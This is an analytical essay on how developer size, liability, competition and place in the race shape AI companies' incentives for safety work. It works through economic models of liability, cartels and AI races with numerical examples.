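Suppose a safety program costs 2 and lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, and the accident would do 100 of harm. The program prevents 5 of expected harm, so it is worth having. A developer with assets of 100 saves 5 by adopting it, but one with assets of 30 can lose only 30, so it would save just 1.5 and does not adopt the program. The program covers its cost only for developers with assets of at least 40.

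This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Adopting the program then removes the developer's whole expected payment instead of half of it. The cutoff falls to 20, so the developer with assets of 30 now adopts the program. Shavell proved a general version of this result. Under strict liability, the poorest parties take no care, and among the rest, care rises with assets. Under negligence, a party starts taking full care at an asset level below the harm it could cause.

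Limited assets also affect which precautions a developer prefers. Halving the harm from an accident is worth as much to society as halving the chance of one. But if the harm falls from 100 to 50, a developer with assets of 30 still loses everything, so the measure is worth nothing to it. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* shows that an injurer with limited assets may spend too much on making accidents less likely, but never too much on making them smaller. A poor developer might therefore work hard to prevent a dangerous failure but neglect ways to contain one.

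The evidence comes from older industries. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that makes people ill long after they are exposed to a hazard. A large company has a reason to hand such work to a small one, which may have closed or have little money by the time the victims sue. They linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in how many small companies entered risky sectors of the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Later evidence is more mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution releases across American states with different liability laws. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in the riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

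These findings support the claim that small firms have less reason to be careful, but they also show how a large company can avoid putting its own assets at risk. It can leave a risky product to a small firm that builds on its model, or put the work in a subsidiary with few assets. A rich parent makes a developer more careful only if courts can hold the parent responsible, which is one of the remedies Shavell discusses. Firms that could escape liability through bankruptcy are also unlikely to choose the scale of operation that is best for society, according to *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997).

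The advantage of wealth shrinks when the possible harm exceeds what any developer could pay. If an accident would do 1,000 of harm, halving its 10% chance is worth 50 to society. A developer with assets of 30 would pay at most 1.5 for this, and one with assets of 400 at most 20. The richer developer would still pay more, but both sums are 5% of the developer's assets. If the safety measure is a delay whose cost rises in proportion to those assets, the richer developer is no more willing to accept it. Shavell noted that drugs with harmful side effects, oil spills and radioactive releases could exhaust the assets of even large companies. In 2026 the biggest AI developers could survive most ordinary lawsuits, so wealth creates a bigger difference in incentives between them and startups than among them. For the worst disasters, it doesn't clearly separate any developers.

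A developer that pays for only part of the harm it causes may not always be too reckless, because it also receives only part of the benefit. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a single company that can release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first. The company's interests match society's when the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does, equals its customers' gains divided by its own profit. If it would pay 100 of a disaster costing 400, the first ratio is 3, so its timing would be right if customers gained 3 for every 1 of profit. If the disaster cost 10,000 and the company still paid 100, customers would have to gain 99 for every 1 of profit. If they gained less, the company would be too eager to release. A company with more assets pays for a larger part of the harm, which reduces that eagerness.

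### Paying for what everyone uses

Some safety work helps the whole industry. If one developer pays for better methods of testing models and publishes them, its rivals can use them for free. The economist Mancur Olson argued that the largest member of a group is the most likely to pay for work that benefits the whole group, because it receives the largest share of the benefit. Size here means a developer's stake in the industry's success, which its AI revenue roughly measures.

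Suppose four research projects cost 20 each and would be worth 50, 40, 30 and 10 to the industry, so the first three are worth doing. If five equal developers each receive a fifth of the benefit, even the best project is worth only 10 to each of them, and nobody pays for any of the four. If one developer instead receives 60% of the benefit and four others receive 10% each, the first three projects are worth 30, 24 and 18 to the large developer. It pays for the first two, but the third still goes undone.

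The large developer gains 54 from the two projects and spends 40 on them, for a net gain of 14. Each small developer gains 9 and spends nothing. Relative to their size, the small developers do much better, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. The large developer can hardly force them to contribute by threatening to stop its own research, since it would lose more than they would. Its own care may therefore not make the others more careful.

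Public trust in AI is also a shared good, but the argument applies less well to it. A research method remains useful when other developers contribute nothing, whereas one careless company can cause an accident that damages the whole industry. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of causing such an accident, the chance of at least one is 41%. The largest developer has the most to gain from public trust, but making its own models perfectly safe would lower that chance only to 34%.

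Someone must also pay to organize and monitor an agreement. Persson, Ganslandt and Vasconcelos (2008), in *Asymmetric Cartels*, observe that many convicted cartels had a leader much larger than its rivals. They explain this by costs that members cannot easily divide, such as when one firm has to raise its price first or collect everyone's sales figures. A safety agreement would have similar costs if one developer had to delay its release first or pay for a system to check the others' tests.

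In the version of this model that Ganslandt and colleagues published in 2007, the largest firm pays a fixed cost f in every period that the agreement lasts. It keeps the agreement if R − f ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, so the most it will pay is

f = R − (1 − δ)T − δP.

With δ at 0.6 and its original payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, Small can give up at most 0.4 per period before it would do better by breaking the agreement. The version of Large that is ten times as big in everything can give up 4. If organizing the agreement takes 2 per period, Large can do it and Small can't, even though they have the same critical discount factor when organizing takes nothing. The version of Large with more to lose can give up 11. But the version that rivals can hardly hurt would break the agreement even if organizing it took nothing, so size helps a firm to lead only if the firm would also lose enough from the agreement's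 collapse.

Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2012), in *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures*, found that moderately unequal industries are the most favorable to collusion. When firms are nearly equal, none of them gains enough to cover the leader's costs. When they are very unequal, the small firms do better by cheating, which is the problem cartel economists usually emphasize. The 2007 version shows that this finding depends on how the firms divide the gains. If each keeps a constant share of the market, the largest firm gains less from the cartel as inequality grows, so it has less reason to pay the leader's costs. The same might hold for a safety agreement that froze every developer's share of customers.

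One of their examples also shows how a leader may use its power. ABB, a large engineering company, led a European cartel in insulated heating pipes in the 1990s. The European Commission found that ABB had used its economic power to make other firms comply. When Powerpipe, a company outside the cartel, tried to expand, ABB planned to drive it into bankruptcy and lured away important employees, including its managing director. Cartels that authorities never caught might have behaved differently, and a firm that can enforce a price agreement may not be good at enforcing a safety agreement. Still, small developers could reasonably worry that a safety agreement run by their largest rival would also serve that rival's business.

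### Reputation and rules

A well-known developer has more reputation to lose than a small one, but this makes it more careful only if a scandal would drive away a larger fraction of its customers than of the small developer's, or is more likely to happen to it.

A scandal may well be more likely at a large developer. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10 million conversations, and users always report it. A developer with 1 million conversations a week has about a 10% chance of hearing about the fault within a week. With 10 million conversations, the chance is about 63%. Journalists and regulators may also look harder at a famous product. But customers have to care about the faults that come to light, and the American national security research institute CNAS (2026) points out that a company's business model can raise or lower its users' demand for safety.

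*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market in which the public and regulators hold an established company to a stricter safety standard than a newcomer. Each company trains a simple statistical system on examples, labeling some with the most useful answer and others with the safest one. Because the two answers differ, a company that must meet a stricter standard loses some performance, and no amount of extra data can fully make up for it. A newcomer with limited data and a looser standard can therefore outperform an established company with unlimited data.

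With finite data, the established company's advantage still weakens as it grows. At first, if the established company collects ten times as much data, the newcomer must do the same to keep up. In the middle range of the results, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much, and beyond that it needs hardly any more. Jagadeesan and colleagues took the exponent behind these figures from research on language models, but they assumed the difference in standards rather than deriving it. They justified this assumption partly by the greater number of people who use a large company's product, and partly by stricter rules for developers that train models with more computing power.

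In this model, the large company is more careful because others force it to be. Its caution helps less careful rivals compete, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warned of a race to the bottom on safety. A customer who switches to the newcomer gets an AI model that performs better but is less safe. If enough customers switch, the large company's caution protects fewer people.

An established company would therefore like newcomers to meet the same standard. Jagadeesan and colleagues gave the newcomer its own safety standard and found that it needs much more data as the two standards converge. Halving the performance difference caused by the standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, or by about fifteen once the difference is fairly small. Strict rules for everyone would protect the large company from competition in general, as well as from rivals that win customers by being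 less careful.

Rules can favor large companies even when everyone is equally careful. If the paperwork for a new model costs 10, it takes 1% of the revenue of a developer that earns 1,000 and 20% of the revenue of one that earns 50. Requiring companies to have enough money to pay for accidents has a similar effect. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that these requirements can make people take more care but can also exclude people with few assets who ought to take part. Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude someone who could easily pay the $100,000.

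Compulsory insurance excludes fewer companies, since a developer would need only enough money for the premium. It makes developers more careful if insurers can see how much care each one takes and charge accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured developer has little reason to take care. Checking whether a developer tested a model thoroughly is much harder than checking whether a factory has sprinklers.

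Critics say large developers support strict rules to protect themselves from competitors. The calculations above show that a company could have this motive, but not that any particular company does. Support for rules isn't good evidence of carefulness either. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that would skip its own tests if it could may sincerely want a law requiring everyone to test, because it earns more when all developers are careful than when none are.

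Defenders of such rules can reply that a supporter's motives don't determine a rule's effect on safety. If a law requires every developer to test for dangerous capabilities, and the tests work, they will find the same dangers whatever the law's supporters hoped to gain. A small developer that leaves the market because it can't afford to comply may have been the one most likely to cause an accident. But it may also have been a careful company that couldn't afford the lawyers, so the effect on safety depends on which costs the rule imposes. A company that wants to keep out rivals has reason to prefer a rule with high fixed costs, even if a cheaper one would prevent as many accidents. Its support is more persuasive when the rule would cost it more than its smaller rivals, for example because the rule applies only above a certain revenue.

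## The case that place in the race and number of rivals matter more than size

A developer whose best model is a year ahead of its rivals' can spend three months testing the next one and still release it first, but a developer with a one-month lead can't, however much revenue it has. On this view, a technical lead gives a developer time for safety work, and the developers most likely to cut that work are those in a close race or slightly behind. Market share and a parent company's profits play no part in the argument, and compute and money matter only because they help a developer get ahead.

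### How much safety a lead buys

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

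Suppose every team's capability is public, and the leader is ahead of its closest follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore lets the leader win as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to

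s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader would suffer from a disaster too, so it chooses the highest level of safety that still keeps it ahead. That level is Δ/e if its lead, Δ, is less than e, and complete safety otherwise. The table shows a small and a large lead when e is 0.5.

| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (Δ) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Leader's safety | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Follower's safety | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |

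If the leader with the small lead raised its safety to 0.3, the follower would overtake it, because the follower would get almost 0.2 by overtaking and 0.15 by letting the leader win.

In this formula, capability matters only through the gap between developers. Capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 lead to the same choices as capabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so two large developers that are evenly matched take more risk than two small ones that are far apart. Enmity (e) matters as much as the gap. If e were 0.2, the small lead would support a safety level of 0.5, while if e were 1, the large lead would support only 0.4.

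In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because the lead has no other use. There is one prize, and winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning by a narrow one. A real company that was a year ahead could use that time to widen the gap or sign up more customers.

### What developers know about one another

Companies rarely know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, where a high μ means that ability counts for more than cutting corners. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

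| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. In a two-team race, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one with 0.9 chooses 0.6. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Which is worse depends on the parameters. If e is 1 and μ is 2, two teams have a 33% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public.

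In that game the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a similar race between two states. Luck matters less when a parameter called decisiveness is higher. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 5 and 99% of the time when it is 50. Luck generally makes the race safer because a state gains less by cutting corners. It also changes the effect of information. With public knowledge, a state that is far behind stops taking risks, but two close rivals learn that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. In their example with enmity at 0.9, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6.

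AI developers can only partly see where their rivals stand, because they can test each other's released models but not the ones still in training. A developer may therefore cut corners because it wrongly believes it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, the US Air Force concluded that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows a country reacting to where it believed it stood in a race, but they chose it to illustrate their model, and building more missiles is not the same as testing them less.

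The follower's precautions also matter, because luck sometimes lets the follower win. In the most decisive races, its safety is only 1 − e times the leader's. A losing developer can also cause an accident while testing its own system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner and the loser contribute equally to the risk, both took less care because each benefited less from its own precautions. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, safety can fall by up to 45%.

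### When the follower gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied the follower more closely. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

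The follower's choice is easier to see in a simplified version. If it waits, suppose that the leader is certain to win, which costs the follower e. If it deploys at once, it has a chance w of winning, which costs it nothing, and a chance d of causing a disaster, which costs it 1. Otherwise the leader wins after all. Deploying is better for the follower when d + e(1 − w − d) is less than e, or

e > d/(w + d).

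Suppose d is 10%. A capable follower with a 30% chance of winning gambles by deploying if e is above 0.25, while a weaker one with a 2% chance does so if e is above 0.83. If e is 0.6, the capable follower deploys and the weaker one waits.

Stafford and colleagues found a similar condition in the full game. A follower cuts corners when enmity is high and the gap is small enough that its current technology could still win. If such a follower catches up, the race can become safer, because the follower now understands the technology better and can get the same performance with less risk. If the follower was too weak or too indifferent to cut corners, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

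This partly contradicts Armstrong and colleagues, who find that narrowing a known gap between developers always reduces safety. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues assume that a developer gains knowledge as it catches up, and that this knowledge makes any given version of the technology safer to use. But a developer that catches up by renting more chips may learn very little about safety, and in that case Armstrong and colleagues' prediction seems the better guide.

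A follower may also start to gamble because the technology has become safer. In one example from the model, with enmity at 0.3, a follower may be willing to wait if its most powerful version has slightly more than a 17% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. When the risk falls just below 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the total risk rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk. A small advance in safety research could therefore tempt a lagging developer to take a risk it had been avoiding. This is less likely when enmity is high, because the follower is already taking the risk.

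### How many rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having more rivals usually makes the race more dangerous because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. With μ at 1, the average gap between the top two is a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. They found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

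*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a firm's size as its compute and money. Each firm divides these resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of doom go up.

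Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at a critical number of firms. According to an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), extra resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, because developers put some of those resources into safety. When there are many firms, extra resources raise the risk. Above the same critical number, firms expect to lose by achieving AGI, but they race anyway because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them just as much as one they caused themselves.

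These results compare whole industries that differ in how many firms they have or how well funded those firms are. They don't show whether a firm with more resources than its rivals would cut safety sooner than they would, or what happens when only one firm gains resources. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the effect of such a gain depends on which firm receives it. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.5 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If new investment adds 0.3 to the follower's capability, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. If the same investment goes to the leader, it can choose complete safety. A government that subsidized or restricted computing power would therefore need to know which firm was ahead as well as how many firms there were.

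Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can gain by committing itself to a slower, safer approach, since its rivals will then slow down too. The same is true of the narrow leader in the first table. If it could bind itself to complete safety, the follower would overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.9. The old leader would lose the race but receive about 0.45, half the value of a probable success, instead of the 0.2 it gets by fighting to stay ahead. A leader with the large lead would do worse by committing, getting about 0.3 instead of 0.8. The promise is hard to make binding, because once the follower has slowed down, the old leader could win the race back by lowering its own safety slightly.

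Polborn, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every firm ends up with a product, and looser restrictions make the product stronger. The least careful firm determines the risk of a catastrophe for all of them. A firm that is stricter than its rivals therefore reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the firms choose the same restrictions.

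Two is the worst number of rivals for safety here, provided that each firm wants to win less than it fears the catastrophe. Suppose each firm values winning half as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and its chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its product. Two firms can settle on a level of restrictions only if loosening them by another 1% would reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 0.10%. The threshold is 0.07% for five firms and 0.04% for ten, so a larger group can settle at a more careful level. This is because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins when there are many competitors.

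In all the models, one developer working alone would be more careful than two rivals, but the models differ on the effect of adding a third or a tenth developer. The effect depends on whether the newcomer is close behind the leader, leaves every firm with a smaller share of a fixed supply of chips, or makes each firm's effort less decisive. A newcomer in AI could do all three at once.

Polborn also allowed firms to value victory differently. The common level of restrictions then depends only on the firm that most wants to win relative to its fear of the catastrophe. The other firms match it, even if they would prefer to be more cautious. Because all the firms would look equally reckless, an outsider could not tell from their behavior which one determined the level. Persuading that firm to slow down could make all of them more careful, while persuading any other firm would have no effect.

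### Racing because the others seem careless

A developer that invests heavily in safety may have an additional reason to race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the payoffs of deploying AGI first and second when the winner takes everything and a catastrophe harms both players equally. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner, costs 1 to deploy and has a 70% chance of being safe, while a catastrophe costs each player 30. Going first is worth 7 − 9 − 1 = −3. Going second is worth −9, because the follower gets no prize and faces the same risk. Going first is therefore better by 6. If the catastrophe cost 300, the payoffs would be −84 and −90, and the difference would still be 6, because a player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it goes first or second.

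The harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison between going first and going second when a developer thinks its own system would be safer. If it puts its rival's chance of a safe result at only 60%, going second is worth −12, so going first is better by 9 instead of 6. Tan calls the extra 3 the saviour premium. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, and would be 30 if the harm were 300. The developer that most fears disaster may therefore be the most determined to win. With the original harm of 30, it would deploy first even if AGI earned it nothing, since it would lose 10 by going first and 12 by letting its rival do so.

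A large developer's investment in safety could convince it that it ought to be first, which complicates the argument that large developers are more careful because they can spread the cost of safety over many users. The developer may even be right that it is safer than its rival and still make matters worse by hurrying. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe result rises with research time t according to 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. With λ at 0.1 per month, twelve months of research give a 70% chance and nine months give 59%, so deploying three months early would eliminate the developer's advantage over a rival at 60%. Two developers can also each believe that they are the safer one, and then both hurry.

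The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither developer deploys. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will deploy if the first developer doesn't. A developer that expected its rival to wait would compare −3 with the value of carrying on as before, and might well choose to wait too.

### One race or many

Most of these models describe a single contest. Once someone has won, nobody can retaliate, so the models can't show who would break a long-term agreement. Stafford and colleagues follow their two states over many periods, but they consider only strategies that depend on what each state knows at the time, so neither state ever punishes the other for something it did earlier.

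The numbers change if the race of Armstrong and colleagues repeats. Suppose each generation of models is a separate race, a disaster spoils one generation without ending the contest, and the lead stays the same. Both developers promise complete safety, and if either breaks the promise, both return permanently to the safety levels in the first table. The leader gets 1 in every round by keeping the promise, which is the most it can get, so it has no reason to break it.

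The follower gets only 0.5 per round. It can win a round by lowering its safety to just below 1 − Δ, which is worth about 0.9 if the leader's advantage is small and 0.6 if it is large. Afterwards it gets 0.1 or 0.4 per round. Its critical discount factor is

(0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.50

with the small lead, and

(0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.50

with the large one. For any lead smaller than e, it equals e. When the gap is narrow, the follower gains more from a breach, but it also loses more in every later round. The size of the lead, which determined everything in the single race, has no effect on whether the agreement holds. Being the follower still matters, because only the follower is tempted.

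This result depends on the lead staying fixed. If winning one round put the follower ahead in the next, a breach would bring it more than one round's gain, and its threshold would probably be higher.

Size may also affect a developer's place in the race, because capability depends partly on resources. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the 2013 model to companies, defines a firm's capability as how quickly it can develop the technology given its talent, money and other resources. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly suppose that a state's capability reflects its national income and military spending. If greater resources put developers ahead, larger developers will tend to be the ones with time for safety work, and someone comparing large and small developers could attribute to size an effect that comes from being ahead.

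The effects of size and place in the race can be separated only when a large company is behind or a small one leads. The large follower is harder to judge. In these models, it is the developer most likely to gamble, especially if it is close enough to win. Spare chips would add to that temptation, while its assets, its customers and a parent company willing to wait for returns could reduce it.

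## When would a leading developer slow down?

In the single race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, a lead is useful only for safety, but a real company also earns money from its lead for as long as it lasts. Customers pay more for a better model and leave developers that fall behind, so slowing down costs the leader revenue even when nobody is about to overtake it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when the leader will accept that cost. In their model, size matters only through its effect on how strongly each firm's profits respond to its own progress and to its rival's.

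### A race against a safety threshold

Two firms develop AI. At every moment each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold marks how capable a system can be before it outruns safety research and the institutions that have to cope with it. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms can't change.

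The risk of disaster is zero while both systems stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable system rises above it, both firms face the same hazard rate λ, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Only the leader's capability affects the risk, so a follower does not increase it by trying to catch up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns a profit of

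e^(αA − βB).

Each firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both develop at full speed. They discount future profits at rate r, and a higher r means less patience, like a lower δ in the repeated game.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. One unit of time can stand for any period. If it is ten years, the firms discount the future at 30% a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by up to 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by up to 10% a year. A payoff of 0.4 is then worth four years of the firm's starting profit.

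### Three levels of danger

Suppose both firms start on the threshold. If they pace, which means developing at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is never any danger. This is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

to each firm, per unit of its starting profit. If both race and the hazard is constant, their profits grow at α − β, but a disaster may end them at any time. The hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

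1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), where the right-hand side is the growth in profit that the firms give up by slowing down together. If λ is below this cutoff, no agreement to pace forever can last, because either firm could guarantee itself the value of racing by going at full speed.

If a leader expects its rival to race regardless, the rival's progress will hurt the leader either way, so the leader gives up (1 − g)α by slowing down. It slows down on its own only if λ is above that higher cutoff. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows one hazard from each of the three regions they separate. Its fourth column assumes that the leader is too far ahead for the rival to catch up.

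| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing |

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but neither wants to pace while the other races. This is the stag hunt again. It comes from the shared danger, not from concern for the public, because a disaster in the model costs a firm only its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to others.

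With ten-year units, the firms in the example can sustain pacing only if the hazard is at least 5% a year, and faster growth raises that cutoff. If racing together raised profits by 50% a year and safety advanced at half of full speed, the hazard would have to be at least 25% a year. (The model also requires the firms to discount future profits by more than that 50%.) Developers in a booming market might therefore keep racing despite a risk that most other people would find intolerable.

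When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. A more patient firm then has more reason to pace, because it gives more weight to the greater dangers late in the race. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs. A parent company willing to wait for returns therefore makes a developer more cautious only if the developer expects racing to become more dangerous over time.

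Faster safety progress favors pacing in both cases. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 would be enough to make a leader on the threshold slow down even if its rival never did. But when the hazard rises steadily from zero, two firms may still race each other even if safety advances at almost full speed.

### Waiting for the follower

Firms are seldom level. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh propose, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait. Once level, the firms pace together along the threshold. The follower has a reason to hurry, because the leader would lose more by waiting for a slow follower and so would be less likely to wait.

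Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, the follower has 0.1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader paces, the gap closes at a speed of 0.5, so the follower catches up in 0.2 units of time, or two years. The leader's profit stays level during those years because its progress and the follower's cancel out. After discounting, the two years are worth 0.150 to the leader, and everything after them is worth 0.549 times its value at the date the follower catches up.

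Racing from the start is worth 0.3448 to the leader. If the leader slows down and the follower stops racing once it has caught up, the leader gets 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.400, or about 0.370, which is about 7% more. If both race from then on, the leader gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The leader's decision therefore depends on the follower's promise to stop racing, which the follower doesn't have to keep for another two years.

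A longer lead makes the leader less willing to wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that a leader on the threshold waits only if its lead is shorter than about 0.29, or three years of full-speed development. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about five months. They prove more generally that widening the gap never makes a racing leader wait. If the hazard is above the higher cutoff, a leader on the threshold waits however long its lead is.

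Fudenberg and Koh's result is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead leaves more room for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a longer lead takes longer to give away and earns more in the meantime. Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion is more plausible for a race with one decisive prize, and Fudenberg and Koh's for a market in which being far ahead is itself profitable.

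Timing matters too, because a pause doesn't remove the danger at once. A system that is already above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up. Suppose two level firms face a constant hazard of 0.9. If they are six months of full-speed work above the threshold, they need to pause for a year, and pausing and then pacing is worth 0.354 to each. If they are a year above it, they need a two-year pause, which makes the plan worth 0.322. Racing is worth 0.345 in both cases, so they pause in the first and race forever in the second. The limit is about seven and a half months, and a leader further above the threshold than that never stops either. (Below the limit, a leader may sometimes race for a while before it waits, so a leader that is racing now has not necessarily ruled out a pause.)

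*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, describes a starker version in which the danger never recedes, so stopping prevents only the additional risk from further development. A firm stops when the profit growth from continuing is no more than the increase in the hazard divided by r + λ, the discount rate plus the current hazard. Suppose continuing for a year would add 20% to profit and 5 percentage points to the yearly hazard, and the discount rate is 10%. With a current hazard of 5% a year, the ratio is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, which is above 0.20, so the firm stops. With a hazard of 40%, the ratio is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10, and the firm continues because it already expects to lose its future profits and has little left to protect. A warning that the industry is already in grave danger could therefore make a profit-seeking developer less cautious, unless stopping would reduce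 the danger.

### A shielded firm and an exposed one

Both firms in these examples have the same α and β, but Fudenberg and Koh let profits differ between firms in one of their results. The firms start together at the threshold and follow a grim trigger, so if either breaks the agreement to pace, they race forever. The agreement holds if and only if each firm gets at least as much from pacing as from racing at every capability level they will reach. The hazard must also never exceed (1 − g)α, because otherwise the threat to race forever might not be credible.

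This example, which is not in their paper, applies that condition to two invented firms. In it, g is 0.5, r is 3, α is 2 for both firms, and the hazard is a constant 0.5, which is below the limit of 1. Rivals can do little harm to the shielded firm, whose β is 0.8, perhaps because its customers would find it hard to leave. The exposed firm has a β of 1.2.

| | Shielded firm | Exposed firm |
|---|---|---|
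| Growth when both race (α − β) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Value of pacing | 1/(3 − 0.6) = 0.417 | 1/(3 − 0.4) = 0.385 |
| Value of racing | 1/(3 − 1.2 + 0.5) = 0.435 | 1/(3 − 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.370 |
| Lowest hazard at which it will pace | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The exposed firm wants to slow down, but the shielded firm doesn't and blocks the agreement. Racing together is less attractive to the exposed firm because its rival's progress cancels more of its gains. Similarly, in the cartel models, retaliation is weak against a firm with captive customers because it would lose little in a price war.

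As in the simple repeated game, multiplying either firm's profits by a constant does not change whether either firm would slow down. A small developer with a few government contracts that no rival can take over could block an agreement that a large developer would sign because its customers switch easily. Market share is therefore a poor guide to which firm would block an agreement, unless one also knows how easily each firm's customers can switch.

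A high α has the same effect as a low β. If a developer has enough spare chips and salespeople to raise its α to 2.4, and its β is 1, it will pace only if the hazard is at least 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate α or β for any company, so we can't use their model to determine whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be the obstacle.

A parent company's resources add to a developer's profits instead of multiplying them. Suppose the shielded firm's parent has a steady income from another business, and this income would continue after an AI disaster. It then adds the same amount to the value of pacing and of racing, so the firm still races. The income would matter only if it changed the race itself, for instance by keeping the developer solvent through losses that would bankrupt a rival.

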